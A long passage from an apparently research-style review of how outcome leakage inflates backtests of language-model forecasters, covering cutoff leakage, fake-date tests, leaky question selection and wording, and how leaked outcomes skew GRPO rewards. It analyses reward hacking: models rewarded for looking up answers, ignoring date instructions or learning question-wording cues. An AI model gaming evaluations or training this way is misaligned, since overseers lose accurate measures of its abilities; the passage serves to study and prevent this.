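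Comparing two models on the same questions gives stronger evidence. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 fall after GPT-5.1's stated cutoff but before the later of the two cutoff dates given for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek did better on them, scoring 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. Question difficulty cannot explain this reversal, because both models answered the same questions.

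### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The easiest defence is an instruction such as "use only information from before 2023", which reduces leakage. When Sarkar and Vafa removed their instruction, the share of answers mentioning COVID-19 rose from 6.8% to 12.2%. Li and colleagues found that telling the models to use nothing from after 1 January 2023 closed 48% of the gap between older and newer questions. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics.

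The remaining 52% may not all be leakage. The instruction gave the same date for both sets of questions, so a model that followed it would be forecasting up to about 15 months ahead on the older set and more than two years ahead on the newer one, and longer forecasts are usually harder. But some answers plainly did not follow the instruction. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited the votes in the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that had cleared the way.

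Most violations are harder to spot. Li and colleagues had a model check the written reasoning for references to later events, and it passed more than 98% of the cases. The three models trained to reason at length had slightly cleaner reasoning than the other six but a larger remaining gap, 0.086 against 0.064. Li and colleagues suspect that this training taught the models to build acceptable arguments for answers they had already learned. Model size may also contribute to the larger gap. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes a forecasting agent, cites evidence that larger models memorise more facts. That project also scans the model's reasoning for references to later events, but it relies mainly on using only models with cutoffs before the test questions.

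Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a false cutoff of December 2010 and asked for US growth figures up to 2023. With the cutoff only in the system prompt, the model was right 98% of the time about whether growth after 2010 exceeded 2.5%, almost the same as for earlier years. That figure, which they emphasise, depends on where the instruction appears. When they repeated the cutoff in the user's message, the model refused to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters after 2010 and was right on 69% of the rest.

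They argue that even the second result would not validate a backtest. Once a model has seen the outcomes, a correct forecast could reflect skill or memory, and a wrong one could be a real mistake or feigned ignorance. This rules out certainty, but if a model given the instruction did no better on old questions than on equally hard new ones, that would be some evidence that the instruction works. In the comparisons so far, models have done better on the old questions.

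### The fake-date tests

In *Fake Date Tests*, a working paper from Russia's central bank, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) devised a check that needs neither an unpredictable event nor newer questions. They give a model the actual US figures for interest rates, growth and inflation from a past date and ask for a forecast one year ahead. They instruct the model not to use any knowledge from the three years before that date or from later. They then repeat the request with the same figures but tell the model that the date is February 2030. A model that follows the instructions has the same information both times, so its forecasts should not change.

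They did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version, and used a statistical test to compare the two sets. Three leading open models from 2025, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed the test for interest rates, growth and inflation. The differences were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the pandemic.

One example of such a tilt comes from November 2008, when growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. All three models gave lower forecasts when these figures had their real date than when they were dated 2030. With the real date, DeepSeek-V3.1's output often included an argument that a recession was beginning. The argument didn't mention the financial crisis, and Eliseev and Seleznev found it hard to fault. With the 2030 date, the output described inflation as the bigger danger.

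A failure on this test shows that the model ignored the instruction, but not necessarily that it knew the outcome. In the 2008 example, the prompt forbids using information from after November 2005. A model that drew on the bank failures of September 2008 would fail, although a real forecaster in November 2008 could have used them. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore ran a second test that moved the knowledge limit to the forecast date. All three models failed again, but they could now use the bank failures under the real date, so a difference between the forecasts could be legitimate.

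Eliseev and Seleznev count even this as a bias. A model has much more information about the circumstances of 2008 than it will have about those of a date after its training, so its past accuracy may overstate its future accuracy. They also found at least one clear leak, a Qwen3 forecast dated August 2008 that mentioned the collapse in oil prices later that year.

A model might also react to the date itself, for example by treating 2030 as unusual. A control test kept the knowledge limit at August 2025 and varied the fake date up to 2035. The forecasts generally moved much less than they had between real and fake dates, but in a few cases, mostly with Qwen3, they moved about as much. A reaction to the date could therefore explain some of the failures, but not the large differences around the two crises.

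### Hiding names and dates

Another defence is to remove details that would let the model connect the text to something it learned in training. This often fails because the remaining text is distinctive enough to identify the subject. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from 100 earnings calls, and GPT-4 still identified the company in 70% of them. Removing product names as well reduced this only to 61%.

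Lopez-Lira and colleagues used a more thorough method that also replaced numbers, places and dates. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, 66% of calls from large companies and 31% from small ones. It named the right company for only 7.5% of single headlines about the largest firms, though this was five times the rate of random guessing. A model that cannot name the company may still recall something relevant about its industry or the period, so a failed identification does not prove that the disguise worked.

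Removing names works poorly for forecasting questions. A question about whether Trump will meet Iranian officials by a certain day makes little sense without the names, and a forecaster needs them to apply its legitimate background knowledge.

### Waiting for the model's release

Choosing questions by date is more reliable than changing the prompt. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, which would cover a case like the Biden–Xi meeting. That buffer would have been too short for Llama 2 if a developer counted from the pretraining cutoff, because the tuning data continued for another ten months.

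Testing on events after the model's release date is safer than testing on events after its training cutoff. The weights cannot contain anything that happened after the developer fixed them, whatever the developer says about the training data. Eliseev and Seleznev prefer the release date for this reason. This holds only if the provider doesn't change the weights under the same name and the system prompt doesn't add newer facts. The first condition is easy to meet with open models, because the tester can keep a copy.

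The weaker form of the rule requires only that a question resolve after the model's release, which keeps the outcome out of the weights. The stricter form also requires the forecast date to be on or after the release, so that the weights contain no news from after the forecast date.

The weaker form would exclude about half the questions in FABench for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September, and the stricter form would exclude all of them. A developer who tested either model on 5 October under the stricter form could use only questions posed and resolved within about five weeks. A good score on those questions would be weak evidence of how well the model forecasts six months ahead.

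A buffer hardly eases the shortage, because developers now release models soon after the stated cutoff. Claude Opus 5.5 has a cutoff of June 2026, so a three-month buffer already extends to its release.

A developer who compares several models on the same questions can use only questions from after the newest model's release, so each new model shrinks the supply further. Li and colleagues note that the most capable models tend to have the fewest usable questions. Chi and colleagues instead filter the questions separately for each model, using its cutoff rather than its release date. Their percentages imply that this left 118 of the 120 questions for GPT-4o but only 55 for GPT-5.4. Filtering this way keeps more questions for older models, but the models' scores then come from different questions and are harder to compare. Other researchers keep the exposed questions and try to estimate how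 much leakage raised the score.

### Models trained on text up to a fixed date

The alternative is to use a model with an earlier cutoff instead of later questions. Sarkar and Vafa proposed a series of models, each trained on text up to a different year, so that researchers could pick the one whose training text ends just before the forecast date. Several now exist, mostly for finance research. *NoLBERT* (2025) describes a model trained only on text from 1976 to 1995. The earliest chatbot-style model in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) has a 1999 cutoff, which leaves more than two decades of events for testing.

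The most complete recent series is *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026). They trained twelve models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, using only web pages that a crawler had saved by then. Fine-tuning was harder, because instruction data usually comes from people or models with information about later events. They had a recent model turn pages from each year into questions and answers, but restricted it to words from the page and a fixed list of connecting words, and a program discarded anything that broke this rule. A 2025 model still chose which pages to use. This could introduce selection bias, though a rating of a page's quality probably carries little information about later events.

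Each model has 1.3 billion parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as gpt-oss-120b, the model in the search audit by El Lahib and colleagues. Each took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 chips.

The date limit seems to reduce performance only slightly. Across seven standard tests, the 2024 model averaged 41.8, compared with 41.1 for SmolLM, an ordinary model of similar size. That lead came from a single test of following instructions, and SmolLM did better on the other six. The 2013 model averaged 39.4, so eleven fewer years of text made only a small difference.

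The models' small size is a far greater drawback. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with four options per question, the 2024 model scored 23.7%, which is no better than guessing. PIT, a comparable series with 4 billion parameters, scored 23.1%. Models at this level could not plan a search, weigh conflicting reports and settle on a probability, as the agents in current backtests do. Retraining a much larger model for every forecast date would avoid this problem, but Eliseev and Seleznev consider it prohibitively expensive for now.

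Small models can still handle simpler predictions. Yan and colleagues used theirs to label 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price, always choosing a model whose training data ended before the headline appeared. A one-standard-deviation rise in the label was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. The figure rose to 0.330 when they labelled every year's headlines with the 2024 model, whose training data covered what happened after most of them.

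## How the choice and wording of past questions give away answers

A model with no search tool and no training data from after the forecast date can still get hints about outcomes from the questions themselves. Developers who build a backtest know which questions have resolved and how, and this can affect which ones they choose and how they word them.

### Selection by resolution

Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a developer building a backtest in 2025 could include the question with the answer No. She would have turned 100 in April 2026, so if she had still been alive in 2025, the question would have been open and the developer would have left it out. A forecaster can therefore infer the answer from the year the backtest was built, without any information about her health. The question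 would be harmless in a set collected today, because her 100th birthday has passed and either answer could have appeared.

Questions about whether something will happen before a deadline usually leak in the other direction, toward Yes. They resolve Yes as soon as the event happens but can't resolve No until the deadline. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues tested models on questions that had resolved by January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Nobody could have confirmed a No by January 2024, so the question's presence in the set reveals that the answer is Yes.

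Suppose a developer in January 2024 starts with 1,000 questions like this one, each with a 5% chance of having resolved Yes by then and a 30% chance of resolving Yes by 2036. About 50 will have resolved, all of them Yes. Another 250 will resolve Yes later and 700 will resolve No, but these 950 are still open, so the developer leaves them out. On the 50 resolved questions, a forecaster that gives the correct probability of 30% has a Brier score of 0.49, while one that always answers 100% has a perfect score of 0. If the developer waited until 2036 and scored all 1,000, the first forecaster would average 0.21 and the second 0.70.

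How far a forecaster can exploit this depends on how sure it is that the developer collected the questions before the deadline. Call its probability for that w, the chance of a Yes by the collection date a, and the chance of a Yes by the deadline b. If the developer collected the questions early, this one is in the set only if the event had already happened. If the developer waited until after the deadline, it is in the set either way. Bayes' rule gives

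P(Yes | in the set) = [wa + (1 − w)b] / [wa + (1 − w)].

With a at 5% and b at 30%, a forecaster that is 50% sure of early collection should answer 33%, only slightly more than the 30% it would give without the leak. At 90% sure it should answer 52%, and at 99% sure, 88%. The leak has little effect unless the forecaster is almost certain of early collection, because an early Yes is rare and the question's presence therefore also suggests that the developer waited. A forecaster can be almost certain of early collection when the deadline is in 2036, but much less so when it is a few months after the forecast date.

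Selecting only questions that have already resolved also makes good forecasters look worse than they are. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster that knew the exact probability of each. Its forecasts looked too low until every deadline had passed, then matched the outcomes. Lehmann also examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions collected in August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines after the collection date, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of Yes outcomes, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points.

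### Two affected question sets

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' set had resolved early and needed no forecasting. They don't explain how they counted. If they counted over the 914 test questions, 3.8% is about 35. Even if a forecaster's Brier score improved from 0.49 to a perfect 0 on every one of them, its average would improve by only about 0.019. Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.179 and the human crowd 0.149, so a leak of this size would change the gap between them but not which one scored better.

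Halawi and colleagues simulated forecasts at up to five dates per question. Spacing these dates between the question's opening and its resolution would have revealed information about the outcome, because questions that resolve early usually resolve Yes. They avoided this by spacing the dates up to the official closing date and dropping any that fell after the resolution. This prevents leakage through the choice of forecast dates, but not through the choice of questions.

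Early resolution does not by itself leak the answer. Another of their questions asked whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023, and it resolved Yes on 20 April. They built the set long after the deadline, so they could have included the question just as easily if it had resolved No.

The other affected set is PROPHET, which Tao, Bai and colleagues (2025) built from prediction-market questions and related news. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of its questions were trivial for a forecaster that knew they had resolved by August 2024. Again, they don't explain how they counted, and the figure is for an older version of the set. Tao and colleagues have since replaced the questions with 655 that resolved on Polymarket in January 2025. They still select questions by resolution date and mention no check on deadlines, so the same leak could recur, but nobody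 seems to have published a count for the new version.

PROPHET also uses the answers directly to filter questions. Tao and colleagues wanted questions whose answers the available news could support, so they had a language model estimate, for each article, how much more likely the correct answer was if the reported event happened than if it did not. A question entered the main set of 612 only if this difference exceeded 70 percentage points for at least one article. Because only support for the correct answer counts, a question on which all the news was misleading would be among the other 43. News is therefore probably a somewhat better guide to the answers in the main set than it would be in live forecasting.

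### Questions written from later news

Good questions from forecasting platforms are scarce, so some developers have a language model write questions from news published after the forecast date. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, built the Daily Oracle question set this way. They picked six articles from each day, and a model wrote two yes-or-no and two multiple-choice questions for each article, with its publication date as the resolution date. After filtering, they had 31,510 questions for 2020 to 2024. They defend this approach by reporting that they considered only 28% of a random sample of 50 unfiltered questions from forecasting platforms well defined.

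Questions made from news articles lean towards Yes because newspapers mostly report things that happened. An article about schools closing in Nevada can become a question with the answer Yes, but newspapers seldom report that schools in Washington stayed open, so the matching No question is rarely written. Questions that people write in advance lean towards No. Dai and colleagues found that 64% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No in the set of platform questions that Halawi and colleagues had filtered for quality.

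The wording of a question can also include details that nobody knew beforehand. One Daily Oracle question asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. A forecaster in October would have given this a probability close to zero, and nobody would have had a reason to ask about it, so the address reveals that the answer is Yes. Another question asks whether an apple juice recall will grow to 133,500 cases. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of Daily Oracle questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they admit that this judgement is subjective.

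The wording of a question can also hint that the answer is No. One example is whether the prosecution's key witness in the New York hush money trial will be "someone other than Michael Cohen". The phrase suggests that the writer already knew the witness was Cohen and needed a question with the answer No. This wording helps a forecaster that knows nothing about the trial, though a well-informed one would have expected Cohen anyway.

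Some questions are missing from a question set because their subjects are no longer in the news. If a company shut down in early 2025, someone in 2024 could reasonably have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. A model writing questions from late-2025 news is unlikely to ask this, because journalists have stopped covering the company. The same applies to people who die or leave public life. Without these questions, a forecaster that assumes companies will survive and people will stay in public life scores better than it should.

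### What a weak classifier can learn from the wording

Paleka and colleagues tested how much the wording gives away by training a weak model, a 2021 text classifier called DeBERTa, to guess the answers without any news articles. They trained it on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, so it had to rely on general patterns rather than memorised outcomes. They balanced the answers to yes-or-no questions so that always choosing the same one would be right 50% of the time.

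| Questions | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, yes-or-no | Over 80% | 50% |
| Daily Oracle, four options | Up to 80% | 25% |
| Four-option questions from a newer model with improved prompts | 55% | 25% |
| Manifold | 59% | 50% |
| Metaculus | 55% | 50% |

The yes-or-no result for Daily Oracle is the least well documented. It appears in the main text, but the appendix that describes the test gives only the multiple-choice figure. Dai and colleagues acknowledge an additional explanation for the multiple-choice result, which is that a model generated the wrong options and these may be less plausible than the right one.

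A high score from partial information is not always a sign of a flaw. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice tests, discusses models that answer correctly from the options alone. Some pick the odd one out, but others infer the question, which takes real knowledge. DeBERTa could likewise have learned something legitimate, such as that large changes are rarer than small ones. Its results on Manifold and Metaculus, only 5 to 9 points above chance, give a rough idea of how much such regularities help. On Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions, it scored at least 30 points above chance.

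GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had not trained on these questions, did worse than DeBERTa. Without articles, GPT-4 answered 52% of Daily Oracle's 2024 multiple-choice questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 62%. The comparison is rough because the test periods may differ, but both models are far larger than DeBERTa, and Claude's training data covered part of 2024. Their lower scores suggest that models do not automatically exploit the wording of questions but learn to by training on similar ones.

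### Remedies and their limits

To avoid selection by resolution, Lehmann and Paleka et al. both recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the collection date. Any deadline in the question must have passed by then.

Selecting questions by deadline avoids a bias that selecting by resolution date can introduce. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) kept only platform questions that both resolved and were due to resolve between 1 May and 15 August 2024. This works if the forecast date is 1 May, since a forecaster on that day would know which questions were still open. With a forecast date in March, the same filter would exclude questions that resolved early because the event happened in April, which would tilt the set towards No.

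The remedy leaves fewer questions, especially long-range ones. Lehmann suggests asking forecasters for a probability for each year instead of one for the whole period, so that the years already past can be scored. In a backtest, a developer could shorten a 2036 deadline to the end of 2025, but would then have to restore the questions that are still open and record them as No, because shortening only the resolved ones would preserve the bias.

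A common remedy for questions written from news is to pair each one with a similar question that has the opposite answer. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues had a model change the key people or places in a question while keeping its theme, then used an online search model to find the answer to the new version. Pairing removes the advantage of always answering Yes but leaves clues in the wording. DeBERTa still did well on Daily Oracle, which already had a Yes and a No question for each article. Altering an overly specific question also leaves it overly specific. If a question asks about a body in a trash can on one street, changing the street still produces a question that nobody would have asked in advance.

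A question writer can keep hindsight out of a threshold by setting it with a rule that uses only earlier values, as in FABench's growth question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes many ForecastBench questions of this kind, which ask whether a quantity will be higher or lower than on the forecast date. One template compares a company's closing share price on the forecast date with its closing price on a later date. The rule works only for figures that someone publishes regularly, which narrows the range of topics. Of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues list by source, 3,220 come from a single database of armed conflicts. The developer should also use the list of companies or countries as it stood on the forecast date, because a later list would omit any that have since disappeared.

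Developers can also have a second model check the wording. Dai and colleagues had a model give each question 0 to 2 points on seven criteria, including whether it revealed later information, and kept questions that scored at least 13 of 14. On a sample of 60 questions, the model's decisions to accept or reject matched the consensus of four people 85% of the time. But the four people often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a question was unanswerable before the article appeared was 0.02, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

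The question about the trash can passed this check. A stricter checker might have caught the address, but checking one question at a time cannot detect a pattern spread across thousands. Better question writing seems to help: accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from as much as 80% to 55% when Paleka and colleagues used a newer model and improved prompts. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes questions with short free-form answers, which avoid the problem of implausible options, though every question is still based on something that made the news.

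### How training can teach the pattern

A forecaster that has not been trained on resolved questions can infer that a question about 2036 must have resolved Yes only if it first infers that it may be in a backtest. Training can remove the need for that inference. If the training set contains many questions with distant deadlines, all resolved Yes, rollouts that give higher probabilities receive higher rewards, so GRPO makes high forecasts on such questions more likely, whatever reasoning led to them. The model can then learn to give a high probability whenever the deadline is far away, without searching or having memorised any outcomes. It could learn to treat street addresses and exact quantities in the same way.

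Training on earlier questions and testing on later ones does not expose this kind of leakage. The split keeps the test outcomes out of training, but if a developer built both sets by the same procedure, both contain the same pattern. DeBERTa's high accuracy came from such a split. Using only questions from after the model's release has the same weakness if someone selected or wrote those questions once the outcomes were known.

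The pattern does not hold for live questions, which also include events that will never happen. Lehmann warns that models trained on such feedback may forecast worse. If an event has a 30% chance of happening and the model has learned to answer 90%, its expected Brier score is 0.57, compared with 0.21 for a forecast of 30% and 0.25 for always answering 50%.

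## What leaked outcomes do to the reward in reinforcement learning

A leaked outcome inflates the score in a backtest, and in training it also changes the model, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned the higher reward. We can calculate how strong this effect is from the reward that Afifi and colleagues use, 1 − (p − y)².

Suppose the information public on the forecast date supports a probability q of Yes. An honest forecast of q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), so its average reward is

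1 − q(1 − q).

A forecaster that finds the outcome and reports it receives a reward of 1 every time, so looking up the answer raises the expected reward by q(1 − q). This gain is 0.25 when q is 50%, 0.21 at 30%, 0.09 at 10% and about 0.02 at 2%.

The premium is largest on the most uncertain questions, which developers prefer for training. Afifi and colleagues keep only markets whose price on the forecast date was between 10% and 90%. If those prices were about right, finding the outcome raised the expected reward by at least 0.09 on every question. Their agent's search results are filtered for leaks, which makes outcomes harder to find but does not reduce the reward for finding one.

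Better judgement raises the reward much less than finding the outcome does. If the right probability is 30%, reporting 40% lowers the reward by only 0.01 on average, and reporting 50% lowers it by 0.04. A forecast would have to be 46 percentage points off for correcting it to raise the reward as much as finding the outcome.

### A group of eight rollouts

Suppose a question has q at 30% and eight rollouts. Six find nothing from after the forecast date and report 30%, while two find a news report of the outcome and give that outcome a probability of 100%. GRPO calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's own reward. The average is 0.6325 if the answer is Yes and 0.9325 if it is No.

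| | Reward if Yes | Advantage if Yes | Reward if No | Advantage if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six honest rollouts | 0.51 | −0.1225 | 0.91 | −0.0225 |
| Two that found the outcome | 1 | +0.3675 | 1 | +0.0675 |

The honest rollouts score below average whether the answer is Yes or No, so training makes text like theirs less likely, even though 30% was the best forecast anyone could have made on the forecast date. Averaged over the two outcomes, their advantage is −0.0525, against +0.1575 for the two rollouts that found the answer. If six of the eight rollouts find the answer, the average advantage of the remaining two honest ones falls to −0.1575. Once all eight find it, every advantage is zero and the question no longer provides a training signal.

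The reward for looking up the answer is also much steadier than the reward for judgement. A rollout that finds the outcome earns more than an honest forecast on every question. Better judgement earns more only on average. If an event has a 30% chance of happening, a forecast of 30% earns 0.07 more than a forecast of 40% when the answer is No, but 0.13 less when it is Yes. Its average lead is only 0.01, and it would take about 80 similar questions for that lead to equal one standard error.

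Levy tested how much this kind of noise interferes with learning, using arithmetic problems with answers from 25 to 75. One training run rewarded a small model for the correct answer. A second treated the answer as a percentage chance, drew 100 with that chance and 0 otherwise, and rewarded the model for being close to the draw. A third rewarded only the correct format. With one set of random draws, the second run ended closer to the first, but with another it ended closer to the third. A forecaster trained on leaky questions would receive this noisy reward for judgement, along with a nearly noiseless reward for looking up the outcome.

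Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as the original GRPO does, would make the problem worse. Without the division, lookups gain little on questions that were almost certain. In the group above, the division makes the advantages −0.58 and +1.73 for either outcome and any q. Honest forecasts vary in practice, so the advantages would be less uniform, but looking up the outcome of a near-certain question could still receive far more weight than it should.

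GRPO also adjusts the search queries, and a query gains from the premium only if it makes finding the outcome more likely. When q is 30%, a query that raises that chance from 10% to 30% adds 0.042 to the average reward, about as much as correcting a forecast that was 20 points off. If a leak filter blocks most reports of outcomes, training favours the queries whose results still include one. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by training on open questions, whose outcomes no query can find.

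### When every rollout reads the same leak

Some developers collect the evidence before training and put it in the prompt. The model then doesn't search, so it cannot learn to search for outcomes. But if the evidence for a question contains a leak, the leak appears in every rollout on that question.

Suppose the evidence reveals that the answer is Yes, and four rollouts end in forecasts of 60%, 80%, 90% and 99%. Their rewards are 0.84, 0.96, 0.99 and 0.9999, so the most extreme forecast earns the highest reward and the most cautious one falls 0.107 below the average. Extreme forecasts normally lose heavily when they turn out wrong, but with a leak they are on the right side almost every time, so training keeps pushing the model towards 0% and 100%.

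Turtel and colleagues fixed the evidence this way in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They started with 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions and for each one drew a random forecast date between its opening and its scheduled close. They used Exa.ai, a search service that can filter by day, to fetch news headlines from before that date. If a question resolved early because the event had already happened, its forecast date could fall after the resolution, and the headlines could report the outcome. The paper describes no rule against this for the training questions.

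They screened the test set more carefully. Because Exa.ai can get an article's date wrong, they had OpenAI's o3 model flag test questions whose headlines contained information that should not have been known, and excluded those questions. They did not report how many they excluded, though that number would have given some idea of how many training questions had the same fault. On the remaining 1,265 test questions, their best model's forecasts, averaged over seven runs, had a Brier score of 0.190. The model scored 0.215 before training. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202, and the market price scored 0.151. Training on headlines that may have leaked information still improved forecasts on screened questions, though cleaner headlines might have improved them more.

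Scott Jeen, Matthew Aitchison and the forecasting company Mantic describe a similar design in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, which Thinking Machines published in March 2026. Before training, Mantic's research agents gathered information on about 10,000 questions and stored it as fixed prompts. During training, gpt-oss-120b made eight forecasts from each prompt and received a reward based on the Brier score. The post does not explain how the agents excluded pages published after the forecast date.

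Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on questions from a Metaculus tournament, slightly above the best general models. The tournament uses a logarithmic scale on which always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. A second version, trained without the research or Mantic's forecasting tools, gained only 3 points.

Collecting the evidence while the questions are still open keeps out pages published after they resolve. A LessWrong post, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, describes writing a summary for each question when the set is built, then waiting a few months for the questions to resolve before training on them. The post reports that improvement levelled off at a point that depended on the length of the summaries. A model trained this way also gets no practice in deciding what to search for.

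### Why these habits should hurt on open questions

A model that has learned to search for outcomes will waste some searches on a question that hasn't resolved yet. That alone might do little harm. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, so the gap between two rollouts that forecast without the outcome is the same whether or not other rollouts in the group looked it up. A capable model could learn to look for the outcome first and forecast carefully when it finds none.

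But when outcomes are usually findable, finding none is itself evidence. Suppose that in training, searches find a report of the event 80% of the time if it happened, and never if it did not. For a question with q at 30%, the probability of Yes when the search finds no report is

0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%.

A forecast of 8% therefore earns the highest reward in training. On an open question, nobody can find a report whether or not the event will happen, so the right forecast is still 30%. A model that still answers 8% has an expected Brier score of 0.26, compared with 0.21 for answering 30% and 0.25 for always answering 50%.

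Leaks in fixed evidence should cause overconfidence, especially if they are subtle. Learning to believe explicit reports of the outcome does no harm, because the model will not see such reports in live use. With ranking leakage, however, the search engine ranks articles higher if their predictions later proved correct, so the first article's prediction might be right 95% of the time in training but only 60% of the time live. The first result of a live search looks much the same as in training, and a model that still answers 95% has an expected Brier score of 0.36, against 0.24 for an answer of 60%.

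The model's reasoning may also become less reliable. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that rewarding a single realised outcome can lead a model to rationalise that outcome. A leak would make this more likely, because a rollout with access to the answer receives almost the full reward however weak its argument.

All of this follows from the reward, but how strongly a real model would pick up these habits depends on how often outcomes leak and how well the model distinguishes training from live use.

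### What AlphaBet's proof assumes

In the AlphaBet paper of October 2026, Ye and colleagues prove that an outcome reward trains both good research and honest reporting, provided that no outcomes leak. Their Proposition 1 concerns an agent that searches a dated archive, and it uses three probabilities for each question and forecast date:

- q is the best forecast given everything in the archive up to that date.
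- h is the best forecast given only what the agent retrieved, plus any notes it kept from earlier dates.
- p is the forecast that the agent reports.

Let D(a, b) be the average score lost by reporting b when the right probability is a. For the yes-or-no Brier score, this is (a − b)². According to the proposition, the agent with the highest expected reward is the one with the smallest expected total of

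D(q, h) + D(h, p).

Ye and colleagues call the first term the information gap and the second the reporting gap. Suppose the full archive supports a forecast of 20% on half of a set of questions and 60% on the other half, but the agent's articles do not show which half a question belongs to. Then h is 40% and the information gap averages 0.04. If the agent reports 50%, the reporting gap adds 0.01. The agent can reduce the information gap by finding better articles and the reporting gap by judging them better.

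The proof requires two conditions. First, the retrieved material and notes must add no information about the outcome beyond the whole archive up to the forecast date, so that the probability of Yes given all of these is still q. A retrieved page from after the forecast date breaks this condition. Second, the agent's report must add no information about the outcome beyond the retrieved material and notes, so that the probability of Yes given all of these is still h. This condition fails if the model remembers the outcome from training.

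A retrieval leak breaks the step that turns a difference in scores into the information gap. This step compares the score of q with the score of h, averaging over outcomes as if Yes still had probability q. But once the agent has read the outcome, the probability of Yes is 0 or 1, and so is h. With q at 30%, the formula gives an average loss of 0.21 from the information gap, but the agent actually scores 0.21 better than an ideal forecaster that reports q. Because the sign is wrong, the agent with the highest reward is no longer the one with the smallest gaps. An outcome remembered from training breaks the next step, which yields the reporting gap, in the same way.

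Neither condition rules out leaks from the choice of questions. The proposition defines its probabilities over the resolved questions used for training. So if every such question with a 2036 deadline resolved Yes, q is 100% for those questions, and both conditions can still hold.

### How AlphaBet was trained and what it achieved

Ye and colleagues tried to meet these conditions by controlling the dates. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released on 28 July 2025, on questions with forecast dates from 1 August 2025 to 28 February 2026. The agent searched only stored copies of news articles dated on or before the forecast date. It could also run short calculations in Python. The article-ranking software dates from June 2025, so later events could not affect its rankings.

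For each question and forecast date, the agent made 16 rollouts and received the negative Brier score as its reward, minus small penalties for badly formatted answers. In the main version, the agent forecast each event at several dates and started afresh each time. In another version, it carried notes from one date to the next and did slightly worse.

The tests used events from March to May 2026 in the question sets Forecast-Dojo and FutureX. Many questions had more than two possible answers, and the paper's Brier score sums the squared errors for every answer. The score runs from 0 to 2, so it is not comparable with the yes-or-no scores above.

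| | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

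Training brought the model's performance close to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same tools, but the crowd's forecasts on Forecast-Dojo were still better than both. Training on several dates per event, rather than one, helped most when the resolution was far off. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 on forecasts made more than 14 days before an event closed and by 0.017 on those made within three days.

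A further experiment suggests that training did not teach the agent to find many more outcomes. Ye and colleagues took the articles that the agent had retrieved before and after training and gave both sets to four models without search tools. The articles found after training improved these models' Brier scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. A model that reads the outcome should score close to 0, so even if found outcomes explained the whole improvement, the trained agent would have found them on only about 2% more of the tasks. The experiment does not rule out leaks that the agent was already finding before training.

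Most of the improvement came from how the model used its evidence. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the original. Without articles, it scored 0.765 against the original's 0.801. Giving every answer equal probability would score almost the same as the trained model did without articles, so training had apparently made the model less overconfident rather than taught it to read answers from the wording of the questions.

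### Leakage from one training question to the next

Even if the evidence is clean, training on one question can put some information about its outcome into the model's weights, which can help the model answer related questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on who won an election and is then asked who will win the primaries. The election winner must already have won a primary, so the first outcome can settle the second question.

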